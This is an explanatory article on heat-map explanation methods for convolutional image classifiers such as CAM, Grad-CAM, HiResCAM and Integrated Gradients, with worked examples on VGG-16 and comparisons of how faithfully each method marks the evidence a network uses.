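# Heat maps that locate the image region behind a convolutional classifier's decision

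## What a heat map of an image classifier is made from

A heat map of an image classifier is a grid of scores laid over a photograph, high where a method places the evidence for the classifier's decision. The maps discussed here are post-hoc explanations, which people compute from a trained network without changing it. Many of the methods were built for convolutional networks, which keep the layout of the photograph through most of their layers.

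VGG-16, a convolutional network from the University of Oxford, takes in a photo and returns a label. In *Using KL-divergence to focus Deep Visual Explanation*, Babiker and Goebel (2017) ran it on everyday photographs from the COCO collection and got the label "racket" more than once. A photo with a racket in it usually has a player in it too, and perhaps a net and a ball, so the label alone does not show which part of the photo led to it. This matters more when the label is wrong. *An Introduction to Deep Visual Explanation*, a companion paper by Babiker and Goebel (2017), lists "volleyball", "warplane" and "letter opener" among the same network's mistakes.

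### From photograph to label

In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced VGG-16, one of a family of networks with 11 to 19 layers of trained weights. They trained it on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Its first guess is wrong on about 30% of ImageNet's validation photos, and newer classifiers are much more accurate, but its layers run in a single sequence and are easy to follow.

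The input to VGG-16 is a colour image of 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers across the three colour channels. The image passes through 13 convolutional layers. A filter is a small set of weights that slides over the grid. At each position, the layer multiplies the 3×3 patch of values under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and sets any negative result to zero. The grid of responses from one filter is a feature map, so a layer with 512 filters has 512 feature maps. The convolutions keep the height and width of the grid, and five max-pooling layers shrink it, each keeping only the largest value in every 2×2 block.

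The table follows one photo through the five blocks of convolutions. The name conv5_3 stands for the third convolution in the fifth block, and pool5 for the pooling layer after it. The last two columns come from *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014). They show how wide a window of the photo can influence one cell at each layer, and how far that window moves from one cell to the next.

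| Layer | Grid × feature maps | Window per cell (pixels) | Step per cell (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_2 | 224×224×64 | 5 | 1 |
| conv2_2 | 112×112×128 | 14 | 2 |
| conv3_3 | 56×56×256 | 40 | 4 |
| conv4_3 | 28×28×512 | 92 | 8 |
| conv5_3 | 14×14×512 | 196 | 16 |
| pool5 | 7×7×512 | 212 | 32 |

Three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, follow pool5. The first turns the 25,088 numbers of pool5 into 4,096, the second produces another 4,096, and the third produces 1,000 raw scores, called logits, one per class.

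Softmax, the final step, turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If s(c) is the logit of class c, its probability is p(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(j)), where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose there were only two classes, with a logit of 2.2 for "racket" and 0 for "ballplayer". Then exp(2.2) is about 9 and exp(0) is 1, so "racket" gets a probability of 0.9 and "ballplayer" 0.1. Logits of 12.2 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

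### Where position survives and where it goes

At conv5_3, the position of a response still shows roughly where in the photo it came from. The cell in row 3, column 10 of any of the 512 feature maps corresponds to a known patch in the upper right. By this depth, the responses also correspond to recognizable objects and their parts. Yu and colleagues grouped image patches by their conv5_3 responses and found groups of car parts, insects and dog faces, with single filters that respond to car windows or wheels. At conv4_1, the first convolution of the fourth block, the groups were still fur, water texture and slanted lines.

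The fully connected layers have no spatial grid. Each of the 4,096 units in the first one has a separate weight for each of the 25,088 values in pool5 (about 103 million of the network's 138 million weights) and adds the weighted values into one number. Some trace of position can remain, because the weights differ by position and a racket on the left may produce a different number from a racket on the right. But a unit has no row or column to link it to a place in the photo. For this reason, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, expect the last convolutional layer to offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail. Their method makes a region map, a coarse heat map built from the feature maps of a late layer. On VGG-16 it has 14×14 cells.

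When the map is stretched over the photo, each of those cells covers a square of 16×16 pixels, but its value can depend on a window of 196×196, which is about 150 times the area and most of a 224×224 image. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (2017)* shows that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre of the window in a roughly Gaussian shape, so only a fraction of the window has much weight. A bright cell is therefore fair evidence that something near it mattered, but weak evidence of which 16×16 square it was in.

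### Gradient and KL divergence

Most of the methods use two pieces of mathematics, one of which is the gradient. The gradient of the "racket" logit is a list of slopes, one per input number, each giving the rate at which the logit rises as that number rises and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all 150,528 slopes in one backward pass. It can stop at conv5_3 instead and give a slope for each of the 100,352 values there.

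Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the slopes to rank pixels. They approximated the network near a given photo I with a linear function, S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where S is the logit and w is the list of slopes. The pixels with the largest slopes, positive or negative, are those that need to change least to affect the score most. The approximation is good only for small changes, so it can't be relied on to predict the effect of painting over a whole racket.

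The other piece is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · ln(P(i) / Q(i)).

With the natural logarithm the result is in nats; with the base-2 logarithm it is in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Take the two classes from before. On the full photo the network gives P = (0.9, 0.1) for "racket" and "ballplayer". Someone covers part of the photo and the probabilities become Q = (0.5, 0.5). Then

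KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats,

or 0.53 bits. The single terms may be negative, but the sum never is, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping P and Q gives 0.511 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense and anyone who reports one has to state the direction. It also becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that P considers possible.

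### Three meanings of "which part led to the label"

The question of which part of the photo led to the label "racket" can be about sensitivity (which pixels would change the score if altered), sufficiency (which region is enough for the decision) or necessity (which region the decision cannot do without). The answers can be different parts of the same photo.

Slopes measure how sensitive a classifier's score is to each pixel. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) point out that slopes are a flawed explanation because a linear classifier has the same slopes for every image. For example, a classifier of two-pixel images might compute the score 3a + b, where a and b are the pixel values. On an image with a = 0 and b = 5, the slopes are 3 and 1, so the score is more sensitive to a. But all 5 points of the score come from b, and blanking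 out a changes nothing. Fong and Vedaldi note that a non-linear network reduces this problem without eliminating it, and they prefer to delete regions and measure how the score changes.

In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) name two regions that deletion can find. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents one. In their example photo of seals, the sufficient region is a small part of one face, with whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier is over 90% confident that it shows a seal. The destroying region is much larger because deleting it must remove all the evidence for seals.

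In contrast, *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks (2019)* found that deletion generally gives sparser maps than preservation, because fewer pixels have to be removed to destroy the evidence for a class than have to be kept to maintain it. The result probably depends on whether the evidence is repeated in the image. If several seals are in view, keeping any one face is enough to preserve the label, but all of them have to be deleted before the label fails. If the evidence is in one spot, deleting a small area is enough.

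Whether a region is "enough" depends on the definition. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, call a set of pixels sufficient if the network still returns the original class when everything else is masked, and no smaller set within it has the same effect. The sufficient sets found by their tool, ReX, covered about 4% of the image on average across three networks. However, a network can return the same class with much lower confidence when the rest of the image is masked. ResNet50, one such network, classified a photo of a washbasin with confidence 0.6, but its confidence on the photo's sufficient set was only 0.04.

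*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence (2025)* uses a stricter rule, requiring the region to keep at least 90% of the original score when the rest of the photo is blurred. Even so, one photo often has several minimal sufficient regions, so a heat map that shows only one of them is correct but incomplete.

To test whether a region is necessary, Kelly and Chockler mask it, leave the rest of the photo alone and check that the class changes. If a classifier never dropped a label when given more of the original photo, every necessary region would overlap every sufficient region, because masking a region that missed a sufficient one would leave the label unchanged. Image classifiers can drop a label this way, so the overlap isn't guaranteed. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a small set of pixels is enough for "ladybug", adding at most 20 more pixels from the same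 photo changes the answer to a newt, and the whole photo gives "ladybug" again.

They therefore also look for sets that pass both tests, which they call complete. On a photo of a colobus monkey, the complete set covers the muzzle, and without it ResNet50 labels the photo "guenon", another monkey. So this network uses the muzzle to distinguish one kind of monkey from another, while the rest of the picture is enough for it to recognize some monkey. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations (2026)* applies sufficient and complete sets to medical images.

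All these answers depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a classifier may treat a region painted green as grass, which would raise the probability of "giraffe". Blurring a region leaves some of the original evidence in place. Every test of faithfulness, meaning whether a map marks what the network uses, has this problem.

### The evidence and the object

"Where is the racket?" is different from all three questions because it is about the photo, and a person can answer it without a classifier. A map that locates the racket accurately has good localisation. The discriminative region, the part that makes the network choose one class over the others, may be smaller than the object or lie outside it.

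Fong and Vedaldi's deletion maps sometimes highlight part of the object and sometimes something next to it. For a Pekinese dog, the essential part was the face. For a truck, it was the upper half, and covering the back bumper raised the "truck" score from 0.717 to 0.850. For a plate of chocolate sauce, it was the spoon. Yu and colleagues found that VGG-16 used the head of a mouse as evidence for "mousetrap", which they attributed to how often the two appear together in photographs. Judged by how well it covers the trap, that map would be marked wrong, though it may accurately show what the network relied on.

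In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) put a small white square in the corner of every car photo in a training set of cats and cars. The trained network scored 98% on test photos with the square and 63% on photos without it. A faithful heat map of this network has to highlight the corner with the square, so a map that outlines the car is misleading.

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to draw boxes around objects. Because a map may mark only an object's most discriminative part, they added a separate step that spread the marked area to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This step improves localisation, but the added pixels are chosen for their colour and provide no further information about the network.

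### Three uses of KL divergence

Research on these heat maps uses KL divergence in three places, each with a different pair of distributions. A reader can't tell from "KL" in a method's name which one is meant.

The pair may be two sets of class probabilities. One is the network's output for the photo. The other may be its output for an altered photo, such as the one above with the racket covered, or the true label written as a distribution, with probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on the rest. Babiker and Goebel's 2017 method computes a divergence between the network's class scores and the true label, then uses the gradient of that divergence to weight the feature maps.

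The pair of distributions may instead describe a single value inside the network. Adding random noise to one cell of conv5_3 gives the cell a distribution of possible values for this photo rather than a fixed value. The reference distribution is the one the cell would have if it carried no information about the photo. The divergence between the two, in bits, is an upper bound on how much information the cell can still pass on to later layers. If noise has completely replaced the cell's value, the two distributions are identical and the divergence is zero bits.

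KL divergence can also compare two finished heat maps of the same size, such as one from a method and one that people drew. Dividing every score in a non-negative map by the map's total turns it into a distribution over positions. A score of zero in the second map can make the divergence infinite, so in practice people add a small constant to every cell first. The formula also compares cells one by one and ignores the distance between them. For example, if a strip of four cells has scores 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, a second map with the peak moved one cell to the right gives a divergence of 1.17 nats, and so does a map with the peak moved to the far end.

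## Computing a region map with Grad-CAM

A region map is a weighted sum of the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. A forward pass produces the feature maps, so the methods in this family differ mainly in how they get the weights, which set how much each feature map counts towards the target class. The weights are hard to get on VGG-16 because three fully connected layers lie between conv5_3 and the logits. Class activation mapping (CAM), the earlier method, requires a network without those layers. Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) works on an unmodified VGG-16 and gets the weights from a backward pass.

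### CAM and global average pooling

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that apply global average pooling after the last convolution, which replaces each feature map with its average. A single fully connected layer then computes each logit as a weighted sum of those averages.

Let Aₖ(i,j) be the response in row i, column j of feature map k, Z the number of cells in the grid, and wₖ the weight that links feature map k to the target class. The logit s is then

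s = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i,j).

This contains only additions and multiplications by constants, so the two sums can change places:

s = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i,j), where M(i,j) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i,j).

M is the class activation map. It has one value per cell and the average of those values is the logit, so each value gives exactly what its cell contributes. (Zhou and colleagues set the bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output, to zero because it had almost no effect on accuracy.)

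The rearrangement depends on the average pooling, which treats every cell of a feature map alike, so one weight per feature map is enough. VGG-16's fully connected layers weight each position separately and have a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) between layers, so no single number links a given feature map to "racket".

The maps change with the target class. For a photo of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part. The maps also tend to mark the regions that distinguish a class, such as the head of a hen or the plates of a barbell, rather than whole objects.

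To apply CAM to VGG-16, Zhou and colleagues replaced everything after conv5_3 with a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, global average pooling and one fully connected layer. They then retrained the modified network on ImageNet. The share of validation photos whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. The increase is small, but the maps now come from a different network, so they can't show why the original VGG-16 mislabels a photo as "racket".

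### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju and colleagues substituted averaged gradients for the missing weights. On VGG-16, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the photo through the network. Keep the 512 feature maps of conv5_3, each with 14×14 cells, after the ReLU has removed their negative values. Choose a target class, which may be the network's first guess or any other class.
2. Start a backward pass with a 1 at the logit of the target class and a 0 at the other 999 logits. Stop it at conv5_3, which gives 100,352 slopes.
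3. Average the 196 slopes of each feature map. The result is one weight per feature map: αₖ = (1/196) Σᵢⱼ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i,j).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up all 512, cell by cell.
5. Apply ReLU to the sum, so that L(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i,j)).
6. Enlarge the 14×14 grid to 224×224 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly. Scale the values to run from 0 to 1 and lay the result over the photo as colours.

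If every cell of feature map k rose by the same small amount, the logit would change by about 196 times the weight αₖ multiplied by that amount. The averaging in step 3 removes all information about position from the slopes, so the heat map's position information comes entirely from the feature maps.

In a network with global average pooling, all the slopes within one feature map are equal, so averaging them loses no information. Each slope is wₖ/Z, so the Grad-CAM map is the CAM map times a constant, which disappears when the values are scaled in step 6. Grad-CAM therefore generalises CAM, as Selvaraju and colleagues prove.

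Grad-CAM takes little compute because it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, with no retraining. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found implementations that start step 2 from the probability after softmax instead of the logit, which can change the map.

Step 6 removes the scale of the map, so a faint map looks as bright as a strong one. This matters in an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, although they present it as evidence of robustness. They imperceptibly altered a photo of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, and "tiger cat" and "boxer" probabilities below 10⁻¹⁶. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still marked the cat and the dog. A tidy map on an object therefore only locates the network's evidence for the chosen class, however weak, and doesn't show that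 the network predicts that class.

### The choice of layer and of ReLU

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, but people typically apply it only to the last one, as *Combi-CAM* (2026) notes. That paper's method uses several layers to explain networks that estimate where a photo was taken. Selvaraju and colleagues tried different layers of VGG-16 for the class "tiger cat", and the maps got progressively worse for layers closer to the input. Filters in early layers respond to local texture and edges, and an edge in a cat's fur looks much like an edge in a carpet.

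Late layers produce coarse maps. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to help train a network that outlines objects, the network missed the thin frames of bicycles, and they suspected that the 14×14 grid was the cause. Zhou and colleagues found that cutting GoogLeNet back from its final 7×7 grid to a 14×14 grid made it worse at naming objects (35.0% error against 31.9%) but better at locating them (56.4% error against 60.1%). On VGG-16, this favours conv5_3, which has a 14×14 grid, over pool5, which has a 7×7 grid.

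The ReLU in step 5 sets cells with a negative weighted sum to zero. The responses at those cells count against the target class on balance, and Selvaraju and colleagues expect those cells to belong to other objects in the photo. To measure the ReLU's effect, they drew a box around each map's bright area and compared it with a box drawn by people, using one crop of each ImageNet validation photo. The error was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it.

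Another variation, using the absolute values of the gradients, lowered the error slightly, to 58.19%, but the maps looked a little worse. Most ImageNet photos contain objects of only one class, so this test barely penalizes a method whose maps don't distinguish a cat from a dog.

Flipping the sign of the slopes before averaging gives a map of the regions that count against the target class. Removing those regions should make the network more confident in that class. On a photo of a cat and a dog, for example, the flipped map for "cat" should mark the dog.

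### Locating objects on ImageNet

ImageNet's localisation test counts an answer as correct if the class is right and the predicted box overlaps a hand-drawn one by at least half. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of each map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. The network was trained on labels, without boxes. The table gives error rates in per cent. "Top-5" means that an answer counts as correct if any of the network's five best guesses is correct.

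| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients, VGG-16 | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |
| CAM, retrained VGG-16 | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |

The input-gradient results use the method of Simonyan and colleagues, including their step that spreads the marked area by colour. Grad-CAM clearly beats them. Its lead over CAM is much smaller and is little evidence about the quality of the maps, because a wrong label counts as a localisation error however good the box is, and CAM's retrained network gets more labels wrong. Among photos that each network labels correctly, Grad-CAM's box is right 62.5% of the time (43.49 out of 69.62) and CAM's is right 64.3% of the time (42.80 out of 66.60). CAM is also ahead in the top-5 column. Grad-CAM showed that VGG-16 could stay intact with almost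 no loss in localisation.

These numbers are now of historical interest. Networks trained on boxes were already far ahead when Zhou and colleagues published. On ImageNet's test set, a GoogLeNet trained with boxes had a top-5 localisation error of 26.7%, against 42.9% for CAM on the version trained only with labels. Selvaraju and colleagues also ran user studies, an experiment on a biased dataset, and a pointing game, which checks whether a map's brightest point falls on the object. Box scores measure how well a map locates the object, but they don't show whether the map is faithful to the classifier.

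### A case where averaging misleads

A network small enough to check by hand shows what can go wrong. Its last convolutional layer has two feature maps with four cells each, and one fully connected layer computes a score from the eight values. The table lists each cell's response and weight, and the values of two heat maps.

| Cell | Map 1 response | Map 1 weight | Map 2 response | Map 2 weight | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
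|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The score is 4 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 8, and all of it comes from the top left cell. The bottom right cell has a strong response in map 2, but map 2 has a weight of zero, so that response does not affect the score.

With a single fully connected layer, the slopes are the weights. Their average is (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1 for map 1 and (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5 for map 2. Grad-CAM therefore gives the top left cell 1 × 4 = 4 and the bottom right cell 0.5 × 4 = 2. The bottom right cell is half as bright as the top left cell, even though it has no effect on the score and the top left cell produced all of it.

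The weight of 0.5 reflects the fact that map 2 can raise the score. If its response of 4 moved to the top right cell, it would add 4 to the score. But 0.5 is an average over all positions, and Grad-CAM applies it to a cell where map 2 contributes nothing. The heat map would be exactly right for a different network, one with a weight of 1 at every cell of map 1 and 0.5 at every cell of map 2. That network's score would be 6.

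Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed to leave out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each response by its own slope and only then adds up the feature maps:

H(i,j) = Σₖ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i,j) · Aₖ(i,j).

In the example, the top left cell gets 2 × 4 = 8 and every other cell gets 0. The total is 8, the same as the score.

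If the network has one fully connected layer after the last convolution, its logit is a sum of products of weights and responses, plus a bias. HiResCAM adds up the same products, grouped by cell. This is why Draelos and Carin can guarantee that, on such a network, HiResCAM's map at the last convolutional layer shows exactly what each cell added to the logit. If the network also has global average pooling, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all produce the same map at that layer. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as networks of this type.

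Draelos and Carin trained versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of everyday photos with 20 object classes. For every class, they measured the distance between each method's map and the true contributions of the cells. HiResCAM's distance was always zero, as the proof implies, and Grad-CAM's ranged from 0.63 to 3.03.

Grad-CAM nevertheless matched hand-drawn outlines of the objects slightly better, with an average overlap of 31.8% on the ResNet against 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin also showed pairs of maps to 42 crowd workers, who found Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes. For dogs, they judged Grad-CAM's highlight bigger in 71% of cases and HiResCAM's in 14%, but for potted plants the figures were 22% and 68%. Grad-CAM's averaging seems to spread the marked area over more of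 the object, including parts that contributed little, which helps with localisation but makes the map less faithful to the classifier.

This error can be more serious in medical images. Draelos and Carin show chest CT scans where Grad-CAM maps for two lung abnormalities highlight the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM maps of the same network highlight the lungs. A doctor with only the Grad-CAM maps might reject a network that was using the correct region.

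### Other ways to weight the feature maps

Many later methods keep the weighted sum and change the weights. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers in this line of work. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) calls Grad-CAM a standard baseline, but notes that its averaging produces coarse maps that miss small or low-contrast features.

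Three variants come up often:

- Grad-CAM++ drops the negative slopes and takes a weighted average of the positive ones, in order to do better on photos with several copies of an object.
- Score-CAM, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, introduced, uses no gradients. It masks the photo with each feature map in turn, runs the network on the masked photo and takes the score of the target class as the weight.
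- Eigen-CAM, from Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, uses the first principal component of the feature maps, the pattern that accounts for most of their variation.

The extra weighting factors in Grad-CAM++ may have very little effect. Lerma and Lucas computed them at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and found values between about 0.48 and 0.53 on a sample photo, and values clustered around 0.5 across 10,000 photos. If the factors are nearly constant, Grad-CAM++ gives practically the same result as Grad-CAM with the negative slopes removed before averaging. Lerma and Lucas suspect that this removal explains most of the improvement reported for Grad-CAM++.

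Score-CAM is slow because conv5_3 has 512 feature maps and each needs its own forward pass. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) reports that gradient-free methods typically take hundreds of times as much computation as gradient-based ones. Eigen-CAM doesn't use the target class, so its maps for "racket" and "ballplayer" are identical. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) points out that Eigen-CAM does not reflect what the feature maps contribute to the prediction.

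The choice of variant can change a conclusion about the network. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, took three chest X-ray classifiers with nearly equal accuracy and measured how much each network's maps changed during the last stage of training. With LayerCAM, which keeps the positive slope of each cell instead of averaging, InceptionV3 appeared more stable than DenseNet201, with overlaps of 0.777 and 0.699 between the earlier and later maps. With Grad-CAM++ the order reversed, to 0.643 and 0.690.

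### A VGG-16 that is blind to part of the photo

An ordinary network's heat maps are hard to check because nobody knows in advance which parts of a photo the network uses. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) therefore built a network that cannot use one region of the photo. They removed the last pooling layer of VGG-16, so that the first fully connected layer receives the 14×14 grid directly. They then held every weight between that layer and the bottom nine rows of the grid at zero throughout training.

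Only the top five rows of cells can now affect the output. Each of those cells has a wide window, so together they cover the top 170 rows of pixels. The bottom 54 rows, which make up 24% of the image, have no effect on any logit. The network still classified images reasonably well. Its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 87.0%, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the blind zone, and its top-1 accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 71.5%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the loss was small because objects in ImageNet photos are usually near the centre.

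STACK-MIX and STACK-GEN are test sets of 100 images each. Every image shows one animal in the part visible to the classifier and another of the same kind in the blind zone below it. STACK-MIX joins the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photo to the bottom 54 rows of another with the same label, which leaves an obvious seam. STACK-GEN avoids the seam by using generated pictures of one animal on top of another, cropped to fit. The lower animal cannot have influenced the label, so a map that marks both animals is wrong even though it looks sensible.

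For each map, they divided the L2 norm of the part in the blind zone by the L2 norm of the whole map, where the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The ratio is therefore not a share of the area or of the total brightness. The table gives the average ratios, multiplied by 100. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49.

| Method | How it weights a feature map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
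|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | No single weight; each cell keeps its own slope | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | Score of the photo masked with the feature map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in the score without the feature map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | Average slope | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average slope, with strong responses counting more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted average of positive slopes | 28.8 | 28.5 |
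| Opti-CAM | Search for the weights that best preserve the score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | First principal component | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method with one weight per feature map put some of its heat in the blind zone. Because of the squaring, a map with Grad-CAM's average score of 22.7 has only about 5% of its squared brightness there. Grad-CAM's scores varied widely between images (a standard deviation of 13.4), so some maps were much worse than the average. Eigen-CAM scored about the same as a uniform map, which fits its design, since it finds strong patterns in the feature maps without using any information about what the later layers do with them.

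The error comes mainly from giving each feature map a single weight. Gradients are not the main cause, because Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use none and did only slightly better than Grad-CAM. A filter that responds to fur gets a high weight because of the animal at the top, and the same weight then multiplies its response to the animal at the bottom.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simpler network, with one convolutional layer, one pooling layer and one fully connected layer that is cut off from the lower half of the grid. The filters and the remaining weights are random, as they are before training. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive at every cell whose image patch isn't black, and its lower bound grows with the brightness of the patch, even in the lower half.

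The expectation is an average over random networks. In any one of them, the weighted sum at a cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average is positive. The theorem therefore describes only networks at initialisation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work showing that some networks stay close to their initial state during training, but the masked VGG-16 is stronger evidence that the problem persists after training.

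### HiResCAM on a network with three fully connected layers

HiResCAM's score of 0.0 on the masked network does not show that it is safe to use on the ordinary VGG-16, because the masked network tests only one kind of error. A cell with no connection to the output has a slope of zero in any network, however many layers follow it, so HiResCAM always leaves it dark. Draelos and Carin's guarantee is stronger, because it covers how much each cell contributed, but it holds only for networks with one final fully connected layer. VGG-16 has three, and Draelos and Carin state that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee for such networks.

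With ReLUs between the layers, a large change can have a different effect from the small changes that slopes describe. Suppose two cells have responses a and b. One fully connected layer computes h = max(0, 4 − a − b), and the next computes the score 4 − h. If a and b are both 4, then h is 0 and the score is 4. A small change to either response leaves h at 0, so both slopes are zero, and the HiResCAM and Grad-CAM maps are both blank. But setting both responses to 0 would lower the score from 4 to 0. This problem is called saturation, and Eshghi and colleagues list it among the recurring weaknesses of gradient-based maps.

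Enlarging the grid can also misplace evidence. In the masked network, HiResCAM was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% had no effect on the output. The strip in between affects the output through the wide windows of the cells above it. Step 6 places each cell's value around the centre of its window, so evidence in that strip appears too high in the photo or not at all. The other methods enlarge the grid in the same way, and changing the weights does not fix this.

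For sensitive applications, Draelos and Carin recommend either CAM on a network with global average pooling or HiResCAM on any network with one final fully connected layer. Using either method on an existing VGG-16 would require replacing its last layers and retraining it, so the map would explain the modified network rather than the original.

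## Computing a pixel-level map instead

A 14×14 map is too coarse when the evidence is smaller than one of its 16×16-pixel cells. It can't separate the strings of a racket from the frame, or a small watermark from the grass around it. The problem is worse for small photos because the last feature map shrinks with them. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, ran Grad-CAM on a ResNet-18 whose last feature map had 2×2 cells. The heat map's brightest point landed on a relevant object in 0.2% of images, compared with 15.8% for random maps.

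A pixel map of a 224×224 photo has 50,176 scores, 256 times as many as the 14×14 grid. Computing it requires continuing the backward pass past conv5_3 to the input. One full pass is fast, but some methods average over many passes. On Katakam's ResNet-18, a map took 11 milliseconds with input gradients, 16 with Grad-CAM, 104 with SmoothGrad and 132 with Integrated Gradients.

### Input gradients and SmoothGrad

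Simonyan and colleagues' input-gradient map scores each pixel by the largest absolute slope of the target logit with respect to any of its three colour values. The map has no settings to choose and is reliable for one narrow purpose. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether a sufficiently small change to a feature would noticeably change the score. The map's main fault is saturation, which can also leave a Grad-CAM map blank.

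Input-gradient maps also look noisy, with bright specks scattered over the photo. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the slopes over many copies of the photo, commonly 50, each with random Gaussian noise added. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this average is the exact gradient of a different function, the network's score averaged over the noisy copies. Some versions average the absolute slopes instead, which does not give the gradient of any smoothed network.

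SmoothGrad maps are steadier than plain gradient maps but less faithful to the network being explained. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and compared their maps of the same test photo. More noise made the two networks' maps more alike, but it also moved each map further from its own network's plain gradient. They prove an upper limit on this distance that grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise. They suggest heavy smoothing for people who want to learn about the subject of the photos, and less for people debugging one network's mistake, such as someone who wants to know why a particular VGG-16 answered "racket".

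### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by averaging slopes along a path that ends at the photo. The user picks a baseline x′, an image that stands for the absence of evidence and is often all black. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the photo x, averages the slopes on the way and multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel's value:

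IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Here s is the target logit and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photo. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral.

Suppose the score depends on a single value x, with s(x) = min(x, 1), and the input is x = 3. The score is flat above x = 1, so the slope at the input is 0. An input-gradient map therefore gives x a value of 0, even though the score would fall from 1 to 0 if x were 0. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path from a baseline, here 0, to the input. The slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying by the change in x gives 3 × 1/3 = 1.

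That result equals s(3) − s(0). With any number of pixels, the pixel scores add up to the score of the photo minus the score of the baseline, a property called completeness. This is a good reason to choose the method, because users can check the total and use more steps if it is off.

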